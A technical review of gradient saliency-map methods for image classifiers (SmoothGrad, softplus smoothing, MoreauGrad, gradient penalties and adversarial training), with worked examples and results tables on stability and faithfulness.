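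Saliency maps usually show absolute values, and the result depends on whether these are taken before or after averaging. Taking them after averaging gives the size of each entry in the gradient of S_σ. If they are taken first, derivatives with opposite signs no longer cancel. For the ripple function, averaging the signed derivative over a width of 0.01 gives 1, but averaging its absolute value gives 6.4, mostly from the ripple that signed averaging removes.

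Averaged absolute values of gradients are generally not the gradient of any function. For example, the product x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), so with a little noise its averaged absolute values near (1, −1) are close to |x₂| and |x₁|. If these were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, the first would change with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The first rate is about −1 and the second is about 1, so no such function exists.

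Some versions square the derivatives before averaging. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the resulting maps can give contradictory explanations at different values of σ. For example, at a peak of the sine term in 2x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero. The squared score of x₁ is 4 at every σ, while that of x₂ is about 1 at σ = 0.0001 and 43 at σ = 0.001. The paper warns that users may be tempted to choose the σ that shows what they expect. Signed averages can also change their ranking with σ, but each ranking is correct for the model blurred at that σ.

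VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Seo and colleagues found that this variance doesn't depend on the gradient itself. Adding 5x₁ to a model's output raises every derivative with respect to x₁ by 5 without changing the variance, and every input of a linear model gets a score of zero. VarGrad thus measures how much a derivative varies near the image, which depends on curvature, so it can give a score of zero to a pixel that strongly affects the output.

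Noise can also be added to the network's weights. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes two methods that do this. NoiseGrad perturbs only the weights, and FusionGrad perturbs both the weights and the input. By the same argument as before, the average of the signed gradients is the gradient of the average of the perturbed networks.

Computing one map and blurring it across neighbouring pixels takes less computation than SmoothGrad, but it is a different operation because it mixes the scores of different pixels at one input. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared the two by joining several pictures into a grid and checking whether the attributions for a class fell on the right picture. Blurred maps of Integrated Gradients, or of the gradient times the input, located the right picture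 significantly better than SmoothGrad in all but one case. Their scores fell somewhat in a stricter version of the test because the blur spread attributions into neighbouring pictures. Finding the right picture needs only coarse information about position, so the result doesn't show that blurred maps estimate individual derivatives better.

### Smoothing the activation function

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found a way to smooth gradients without sampling. They first showed that barely visible changes to a photograph can make its raw map match an arbitrary target, such as another photograph's map or a line of text, while the network's outputs stay almost the same.

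Their defence keeps the trained weights and replaces each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^(βt))/β.

For large β this is nearly a ReLU, and a smaller β rounds off the kink more. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that if two inputs give the same output, their gradients, scaled to length 1, differ by at most βCd, where d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs that keeps the output constant and C depends on the weights. Halving β halves this limit on how far the gradient can turn. It can still be very loose, since C contains products of the weight sizes of all layers, and two similar images can be far apart along such a path.

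For a single unit ReLU(w·x), replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to averaging the gradient over input noise. The unit's gradient is w when it is on and zero when it is off, so the averaged gradient is w times the probability that the unit is on. The softplus gradient, w/(1 + e^(−βw·x)), equals this average if the noise along w follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. Gaussian noise closely matches it at a width of about 1.74/(β‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

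Both units in the two-input network have weight vectors of length √2, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 12.3. At (0.51, 0.50), softplus with this β gives a gradient of (−0.41, 2.41), compared with (−0.42, 2.42) for SmoothGrad. Softplus takes one backward pass instead of the 50 or more that SmoothGrad takes. If the weight vectors had different lengths, a single β would correspond to a different σ for each unit.

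The equivalence doesn't extend to deeper networks. Softplus also changes each layer's output (for an input of zero, it gives 0.69/β instead of 0), so the softened network may make different predictions from the original. Dombrowski and colleagues report that the maps still look similar to SmoothGrad's, that a β of around 1 works well, and that lowering β recovers the original map after an attack. Maps smoothed in either way were also substantially harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted the smoothed map directly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens units' on-off decisions in a related way, also with a formula, and combines this with averaging over noise.

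Too much smoothing destroys the explanation. As β approaches zero, the switches in a plain feedforward network settle at the same values for every image, so the gradient is the same too. Very wide Gaussian noise has a similar effect because it swamps the image. These maps would be perfectly stable, but Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that, in general, the most stable explanation possible is a constant, which is useless.

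### MoreauGrad: smoothing by optimization

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, smooth the score by looking for a better point nearby instead of averaging. They replace S(x) with its *Moreau envelope*, the lowest value of

S(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2ρ)

over all inputs y. The second term penalises moving far from x, and a larger ρ permits longer moves. If y* is the best point, the gradient of the envelope is (x − y*)/ρ, which equals the raw gradient at y* if the score is differentiable there. MoreauGrad therefore usually returns the network's own gradient at a nearby input with a lower score, whereas SmoothGrad mixes the gradients of many inputs.

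In the two-input network with ρ = 0.01, MoreauGrad gives (1, 1) at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.5, 1.5) at (0.50, 0.51). For the second point, the search stops on the kink, where the raw gradient doesn't exist, and the formula returns a mixture of the gradients on the two sides.

This works because the kink points downwards, like the one in |x|. The function −|x| has an upward-pointing kink, and the gradient of its envelope still jumps from 1 on the left to −1 on the right, because the search moves away from zero in whichever direction x already lies. Zhang and Farnia's theorem excludes such cases by requiring *weak convexity*, which means that adding λ/2 times the squared length of x, for some λ, makes the function convex. If ρ is below 1/λ, the gradient of the envelope changes by at most the larger of 1/ρ and λ/(1 − ρλ) per unit of distance. ReLU networks generally have kinks of both kinds, so Zhang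 and Farnia offer a version that first applies Gaussian smoothing. This smoothing makes a score that changes by at most L per unit of distance weakly convex with λ = L/σ.

Other preferences are easy to add to the optimization. A penalty on the sum of the absolute changes in y produces a map in which most pixels are exactly zero, and a penalty on blocks of pixels produces connected patches. But this sparsity comes from the penalty, just as the smallest solution came from a penalty in the pair of equations with many solutions.

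In tests on three image datasets, MoreauGrad maps withstood attacks better than maps from the other methods, including SmoothGrad. They were about as far from the raw gradient as SmoothGrad maps were, and their distance grew with ρ.

### Stability across training sets

The methods so far reduce changes between nearby inputs. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* asks whether SmoothGrad also reduces changes between networks trained on different data. The paper defines the stability error through the effect of replacing a single training example, in the worst case over datasets and test images, and bounds it for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The bound for SmoothGrad equals the bound for the raw gradient multiplied by a factor proportional to

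(1/σ)^(1/(1 + bc)),

where b measures how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the weights and c sets the size of the training steps. If bc is close to zero, doubling σ nearly halves the bound. If bc is 9, doubling σ lowers it by only 7%. The theorem also assumes that b is finite, which requires smooth activation functions or noise added to the weights during training.

The same paper defines the fidelity error as the worst-case expected distance between the smoothed map and the raw one, and proves that it is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of inputs. The typical distance between a noisy copy and the image is σ√m, which was 58 in the earlier example. Λ depends on the weights and is an upper bound on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance.

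Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that stability must improve or fidelity must fall as σ grows. A linear model, for example, has zero fidelity error at every σ. In any network whose gradients have a maximum length, the fidelity error is at most twice that length, even though the bound keeps rising with σ.

The evidence for the trade-off is therefore experimental. The researchers split the ImageNet training set into two halves of 500,000 images each, trained a ResNet-50 on each half, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. They did the same with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. As σ increased, the two networks' maps grew steadily closer to each other and farther from each network's raw gradient.

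The first of these trends is partly ambiguous because averaging makes gradients shorter, and two short vectors are closer together than two long ones even if they point in unrelated directions. This shortening has less effect on measures of visual similarity and of overlap between the top 500 pixels, which the table gives for a width of 15% and 100 samples. Overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 sets divided by the number in either.

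| Networks compared | Method | Visual similarity, raw → smoothed | Overlap, raw → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, separate training sets | Gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, separate training sets | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| ResNet-50, different training recipes | Gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T (a transformer) | Gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
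| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap between networks trained on separate data, so shorter vectors alone don't explain the greater agreement. The agreement is still low, since an overlap of 0.122 corresponds to about 109 shared pixels out of 500, compared with about 57 for the raw gradient. According to the paper, the largest gains in similarity and overlap depend on a proper choice of σ, which suggests that these measures don't keep improving the way the distance does.

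### Graininess and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues study a different problem, the graininess of a single map. They first replace the pixel scores with ranks so that a few extreme values don't dominate. They then split the map into spatial waves with a Fourier transform and average the waves' frequencies, weighted by each wave's power. This average, the *expected frequency*, is higher for a speckled map than for one with broad patches.

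Their main theorem links graininess to how sharply the network's output changes with pixel values. If a network is trained on data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, then the more it relies on sharp transitions, the more slowly high frequencies die away in its gradient maps. This doesn't hold for every possible network, since the linear classifier with alternating weights has a grainy gradient and no sharp transitions. The proof approximates the network by a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that compares each input with the training examples, and reduces the problem to one training image and one image to be explained.

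The experiments support the link for the networks they cover. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks of the same design with softplus activations of varying sharpness, using ten random seeds for each of four image datasets. On average, the expected frequency rose as the activations came closer to a ReLU. But changing the activation function also changes what the network learns, so the experiments don't rule out the possible causes of grainy gradients from earlier sections that don't involve kinks, such as overlapping features.

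Mehrpanah and colleagues treat each smoothing method as a *surrogate*, a substitute model whose gradient is the smoothed map. They define the *explanation gap* as the squared difference between the original network's gradient and the surrogate's, summed over inputs. The surrogate is often not available as an explicit function, so they estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency. The table shows the expected frequency, multiplied by 10,000, with the estimated gap in brackets. The first two networks were trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the other two are standard classifiers for the full set.

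| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |

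SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% in the plain ReLU network, but by only 6% in ResNet-50 and hardly at all in the transformer. The softplus network's raw gradient already had a lower expected frequency than SmoothGrad reached in the ReLU network. Its gap is zero by definition, because the gap compares that raw gradient with itself. The softplus network is a different model, and its smoother gradient doesn't explain the ReLU network any better than SmoothGrad does.

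The estimate can also miss large differences between maps. Shifting or rotating a map doesn't affect the measure, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But this also means that a map turned upside down would have a gap of zero, even if it highlighted the sky instead of the truck. The small gap for Integrated Gradients shows that its maps are about as grainy as raw gradients, but not whether they highlight the same pixels. The gaps for Guided Backpropagation are probably zero because the method changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, and neither network has any.

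### When a departure from the raw gradient is a loss

Both papers treat any departure from the raw gradient as lost faithfulness, which is correct if the target is the exact derivative at a point. With a smoothing width of 0.01, the functions x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) have practically the same SmoothGrad, although an attacker could exploit the steep slopes of the second. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a smoothed method can give the same explanation for models that behave differently.

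The smoothed gradient can describe the model's response to changes of a given size more faithfully than the raw gradient does. Suppose both inputs of the two-input network start at (0.51, 0.50) and change at random with standard deviation 0.1. Predicting the change in score from the raw gradient (1, 1) gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.28. Using SmoothGrad's (−0.42, 2.42) gives an error of 0.20, the lowest possible for any pair of slopes. Under the definition in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, however, SmoothGrad's vector is unfaithful because it differs from the raw gradient.

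Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure, *infidelity*, that makes the choice of target explicit. It is the mean squared difference between the change in the score that an attribution predicts and the actual change, over a distribution of input changes that the user specifies. They derive the attribution with the lowest infidelity for any such distribution. This attribution approaches the raw gradient as changes to single pixels become infinitely small, and it is SmoothGrad with the same σ when the changes are Gaussian with width σ.

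They also prove that smoothing an existing explanation can lower its infidelity, provided that the explanation varies much faster than the model's response and that its errors at neighbouring inputs tend to cancel. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the infidelity of raw gradients from 4.12 to 1.84, and the most they changed under small input perturbations from 0.86 to 0.23. The infidelity test replaced the digit with a noisy reference image, a much larger change than SmoothGrad's own noise. On ImageNet, where the test removed square patches and the gradients were multiplied by the input, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. An attribution optimised for removing patches reached 0.04. Gaussian averaging suits patch removal poorly because a patch alters many neighbouring pixels together.

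This dependence on the target probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties researchers want from explanations, cites one finding that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness and another that averaging is guaranteed to increase faithfulness under certain assumptions. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting every attribution together with its assumptions. For SmoothGrad, these include the noise distribution, its width, the number of samples, and whether the gradients were averaged with their signs.

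If a map is meant to estimate the relation in the data, its distance from the raw gradient is little evidence for or against its accuracy, because the raw gradient is itself only an estimate of that relation. Agreement between networks trained on separate data is more relevant, since it shows that less of the map depends on which examples each network saw. But as with retrained copies, agreement cannot reveal errors that the networks share, such as reliance on a background feature that correlated with the label in both halves of ImageNet.

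## Training models to have smoother gradients: penalties and adversarial training

SmoothGrad and similar methods work on a finished network. Developers can instead train the network so that its plain gradient is already smoother and a saliency map takes a single backward pass. They do this by adding noise to the training inputs, penalizing the gradient, or training on adversarial examples. For small changes to the input, all three methods are nearly equivalent.

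### Noise as a penalty

Suppose training adds Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to each input x but keeps the label y. A second-order Taylor expansion of the network's output f gives the squared error averaged over the noise:

average of (f(x + z) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·tr H(x),

where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each input. The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalizes the squared length of the gradient. The third is awkward because it has no lower limit, so minimizing this formula directly can go wrong.

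Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training purposes the extra terms reduce to a Tikhonov penalty on the size of the first derivative, with σ² in the role of α. Near the best fit, the errors f(x) − y average about zero, so the third term contributes almost nothing. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same result for networks that fit their training labels.

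The penalty flattens false slopes, but it acts only where there are data, and it flattens the true slope too. In a one-input example, let the training inputs be the multiples of 2π/1000, each with a label equal to the input. The ripple function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) and the line y = x both fit these data perfectly, but at every training point the ripple function has a slope of 11 and the line has a slope of 1. Adding very small noise to the inputs raises the ripple function's loss by 121σ² and the line's by only σ², so training now favours the line. But x − 0.001 sin(1000x) has an even lower loss, because it also fits perfectly and its slope is 0 at every training point, although it is 2 halfway between them.

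Bishop suggested minimizing the penalized error directly instead of adding noise. *Double backpropagation*, from 1992, adds λ‖∇L‖² to the training loss, where L is the loss on one example and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. The method has this name because updating the weights requires differentiating a quantity that already contains a derivative.

For a classifier, the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas most saliency maps show the gradient of a logit. With two classes, ∇L = −(1 − p)∇u, where u is the correct class's logit minus the other's and p is the correct class's probability. The penalty therefore barely constrains ∇u on images where p is close to 1, and training can reduce the penalty by raising p without making ∇u smaller.

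### The worst change within a budget

Adversarial training looks for the input change δ that raises the loss most. To first order, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the best δ moves each one by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If instead the length of δ may be at most ε, the best δ is a step of length ε along the gradient, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's length. For the gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the two increases are 0.7 and 0.5.

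In general, the worst loss is about L(x) + ε‖∇L‖\*, where the *dual norm* ‖·‖\* is the largest value of ∇L·δ over all changes δ of size 1. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) bounds the error of this approximation by λε²/2, where ε limits the length of δ and λ is now the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. Limiting the change to each pixel value instead allows a much longer δ (up to about 12 for a 224 by 224 photograph at 8/255 per value), so the approximation is only rough at the usual limits.

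The two-input network from the first section shows the gap. Suppose its score is the loss and each input can move by up to 0.1 from (0.51, 0.50). The gradient there is (1, 1), so the formula predicts an increase of at most 0.2. But at (0.41, 0.60), which is within this range, the score is 0.57 higher because the second ReLU has switched on. An attack that starts from a random point within the range can find this corner. Adversarial training therefore also works against gradients that grow near the training point, which a penalty at the point itself misses.

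This could explain why Gong and colleagues' maps stayed unstructured when they added the gradient penalty directly to the loss, while adversarial training with the matching budget gave clean maps. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimizing such a penalty. Their comparison rests on a few maps judged by eye, and the failure is not general, since Srinivas and Fleuret got legible maps by directly penalizing gradient length.

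### Small gradients or sparse ones

The choice of budget affects whether the penalty shrinks the gradient proportionally or makes it sparser. Suppose the gradient entries would be 1 and 0.05 without a penalty, and moving away from these values adds half the squared distance to the loss. A penalty of 0.1 times the gradient's length, which corresponds to a budget on the length of δ, scales both entries down by a tenth, to 0.90 and 0.045. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of absolute values, which corresponds to a budget per pixel value, subtracts up to 0.1 from each entry and gives 0.90 and 0. A real network cannot set each entry separately, because the same weights produce the gradients of all images, but each penalty still pulls on small entries as it does in this example.

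Gong and colleagues worked out the budgets for two other penalties. One caps the change within each patch of pixels, which encourages the gradient to vanish over whole patches. The other, the *elastic net*, combines the sum of absolute values with the squared length. They trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if one pixel has nearly all of the total score.

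| Training | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.465 | 89.0% |
| Budget per pixel value, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.5% |
| Budget per pixel value, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.1% |
| Budget per pixel value, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.9% |
| Budget per patch, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, weights 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.574 | 87.7% |

The smallest budget made the maps clearly sparser without reducing accuracy. Beyond that, further sparsity came with a large loss of accuracy, which reached ten percentage points for the network with the sparsest maps.

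Gong and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes maps more consistent across retraining. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts, swapping a tenth of the training images for test images between the two runs. Adversarially trained pairs produced more similar maps than ordinary pairs, even when SmoothGrad or MoreauGrad was applied to the ordinary pairs, and the elastic net produced the most similar maps. This would be expected if the penalty determines the model along directions that the data don't constrain, as weight decay did for the coefficient c.

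A penalty can also incorporate human judgment about where the evidence is. Gong and colleagues used bird photographs with recorded maps of experts' gaze, and weighted the penalty to suppress gradients where the experts had not looked and encourage them where they had. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency and gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The new gradients are exact for the new network. But because training encouraged their agreement with the experts, that agreement is no longer evidence that a network trained only on bird labels finds the same features.

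### Small gradients or slowly changing ones

Multiplying a network's output by 0.1 makes its gradient ten times smaller, but the saliency map looks the same once rescaled for display and is just as unstable. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses *normalized curvature*, the size of the second-derivative matrix divided by the length of the gradient. Moving the input a small distance r changes the gradient by at most about r times the normalized curvature, as a fraction of the gradient's length.

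Penalizing second derivatives directly is slow, so they control the parts of the network that produce them. For two functions of one variable applied in sequence, f = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′)·f₁′.

The curvatures of the two layers add up, with the second layer's curvature multiplied by the first layer's slope. A low-curvature network therefore needs activation functions that bend gently and layers that are not too steep. The method limits how much each layer can stretch its input and replaces the ReLU with a softplus whose normalized curvature never exceeds its sharpness β. Training penalizes β. The researchers also subtract a constant from the softplus so that an input of zero gives zero, which stops it from shifting every layer's output.

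They compared the result with other training methods on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 and gradients of the loss. The last column gives accuracy under attacks of length 0.1.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
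| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Low-curvature training cut the normalized curvature by three quarters but made the gradient slightly longer. It barely improved robustness to attacks, whereas the gradient penalty improved it a great deal. A network can thus have a much steadier gradient without being much more robust. Combining the two methods made the network nearly as robust as adversarial training did, and took about 350 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 500 for adversarial training and 100 for ordinary training. None of these networks lost much accuracy, but the adversarial perturbations were also kept very small.

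The gradient penalty also reduced normalized curvature, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect this is because of how the loss is computed from the logits, and the two-class case supports this explanation. In that case, the second-derivative matrix of L is (1 − p)(p∇u∇uᵀ − ∇²u), so dividing by the length of ∇L cancels the factor 1 − p and leaves a part of size p‖∇u‖. Shorter logit gradients therefore mean lower normalized curvature of the loss, even if the curvature of the logits is unchanged.

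Loss gradients were more than ten times as long on test images as on training images, while normalized curvature was nearly the same on both. The cancelled factor, 1 − p, probably explains this too. Networks are more confident on the images they trained on, so 1 − p is smaller for those images.

In tests with random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1, the combined method reduced the relative change in the gradient by about a factor of ten. This noise is tiny compared with changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255, which moves the image a distance of 1.7. With a normalized curvature of 25, a move of 0.001 should change the gradient by about 2.5%, but at a distance of 1.7 the bound places no useful limit on the change.

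### Why robust gradients resemble the image

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew wide attention to the legibility of robust models' gradients in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They plotted loss gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people would pick out. For the photographs, they processed the gradients only by clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaling the rest. Their explanation is that people are also insensitive to the small changes used in training, so a network that learns to ignore them comes closer to human vision.

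Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust models being aligned with human vision still relied mostly on visualizations.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the resemblance. They define the *alignment* of an image x with the gradient ∇S of its class score as

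α(x) = |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖,

which is the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient. They define robustness at x as the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

For a linear two-class classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, the distance from x to the decision boundary equals the alignment between x and the gradient. The boundary is the set where w·x = 0, so its distance from x is |w·x|/‖w‖. This is also the alignment, because the gradient is w. At x = (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance and an alignment of 3. Weights of (3, 4) raise both to 5, the maximum for this x. A linear classifier is therefore as robust as possible at an image only when its gradient looks like the image.

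A constant term can make the alignment differ from the distance to the boundary. For example, the score 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 10 has an alignment of 0 at (3, 4), since 12 − 12 = 0, but the point is 10/5 = 2 away from the boundary.

ReLU networks behave like the linear case if they have no constant terms, or *biases*. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and from this it follows that S(x) = x·∇S(x). The two-input network is an example: at (0.50, 0.51), its gradient is (−2, 4), and −2 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.51 = 1.04, which is the score. With biases, an extra term appears:

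S(x) = x·∇S(x) + (the sum of each bias times the score's derivative with respect to it).

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2, so its score there comes entirely from the biases. Etmann and colleagues estimate robustness by dividing the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival by the length of that lead's gradient. They show that this estimate is at most the alignment between the image and the lead's gradient, plus a bias term. A network can therefore become more robust through its biases without its gradient looking any more like the image. The link between robustness and alignment is even weaker for the gradient of a single logit.

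They tested the link with double backpropagation, training 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a range of penalty strengths. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On digits, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the bias term began to account for much of the lead.

The two datasets differed more on individual images, where robustness and alignment were highly correlated for the digits but showed no visible correlation for ImageNet. Before absolute values were taken, the product of image and gradient was negative about as often as positive. Etmann and colleagues conclude that the link between robustness and alignment is strong only where a network is nearly linear, and conjecture that the penalty made their ImageNet networks more linear.

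They acknowledge that alignment is also an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. It depends on how the pixels are coded, since a black region coded as 0 adds nothing to the product. A copy of the whole image, background included, would have the highest possible alignment but would not show what the network uses.

Conversely, aligning gradients with human perception seems to make classifiers more robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception, and these classifiers became significantly more robust on several datasets and architectures. Etmann and colleagues had already proposed a penalty to encourage alignment, but warned that it would also shorten the gradient, which could increase robustness by itself. Neither direction of this link explains why the image-like part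 of the gradient remains after training, a question that the off-manifold hypothesis of Srinivas and colleagues addresses.

### Sparser maps and a disputed loss of stability

Adversarial training may make explanations less stable in one respect, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026). The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing step inside the network on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The attack budget was 0.1 of the pixel range for the first two datasets and 1/255 for ImageNette.

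The study computed the scores for plain gradients on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly from each dataset. *Relative output stability* is the largest value, over nearby inputs with the same prediction, of the relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
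| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy (under attack) | 89.9% (9.5%) | 79.9% (67.7%) | 80.3% (66.8%) |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (under attack) | 90.9% (4.8%) | 80.5% (54.3%) | 80.8% (53.9%) |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy (under attack) | 96.3% (1.6%) | 70.8% (12.2%) | 66.6% (13.5%) |
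| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and the output stability worse on every dataset, and the same happened with Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while relative output stability worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 and accuracy fell by ten points. The ImageNette network lost the most accuracy, 25 points, and had the smallest gain in sparsity, which was close to zero.

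The worse output stability may come largely from how the measure works. It divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training is designed to make the logits change less. Suppose a small change to the input alters an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 2, a ratio of 0.1. If a robust network's map changes by 10% and its logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which is twice as bad even though the map changed half as much. The numerator is also a problem for sparse maps, because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, and many of those scores are close to zero.

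The study also compared maps before and after adding noise that left the prediction unchanged, this time without dividing by the logits. By this measure, the adversarially trained networks' maps were more stable than the ordinary networks' maps on all three datasets. The trade-off matters to someone who wants equal outputs to have equal explanations, but it is weak evidence that robust networks' maps fluctuate more.

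The proposed fix is *feature-map smoothing*. After the network's first block of layers, a Gaussian filter blurs each feature map over a 3×3 window, a learned layer mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the unblurred maps. The argument for it uses a network with a single unit, H(w·x). Its gradient is H′(w·x)w, which changes by at most max|H″| × ‖w‖² per unit of distance, so a function that bends less has a steadier gradient. Extending this argument to blurring neighbouring positions in a deep network relies on intuition rather than a derivation.

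Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost output stability on Fashion-MNIST and about four fifths on ImageNette, where accuracy fell by another four points. On CIFAR-10 it barely changed the score, from 2.55 to 2.54. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores and reports one Integrated Gradients score on CIFAR-10 as both 4.36 and 4.16, so small differences are weak evidence.

The study concludes that local smoothing in general improves stability, not just the Gaussian filter. Its results on this are mixed. With Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a mean filter worsened the adversarially trained network's score from 9.19 to 10.18, and a median filter worsened it to 11.94. The evidence is stronger for stability under input noise, which smoothing improved further on every dataset. In a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels, the plain gradients of all three kinds of network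 did about equally well on Fashion-MNIST. On the other two datasets, the smoothed network's gradients did somewhat better than the ordinary network's.

In the same study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 images without being told which network each map came from. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

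| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants called the ordinary maps too noisy and described the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete. The preference was clear, but even the best maps scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The ratings measure people's impressions of the maps, not whether they learned anything true from them. Participants trusted the adversarially trained networks a full point more than the ordinary ones, although the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images.

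### How far robust networks remain from natural images

If robust training brought networks close to human vision, the inputs they confidently assign to a class should resemble natural images of that class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also from March 2026, tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. For each class, it followed the gradient from random noise until the network's confidence exceeded 90%, then examined how the resulting inputs varied.

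Natural images of a class vary in effectively about 10 directions, on a scale where 1 means all the variation lies along one line and 3,072 means it is equal in every direction. The inputs that an ordinary network accepted varied in about 3,060 directions, nearly the whole space, and those that the most robust networks accepted still varied in about 250.

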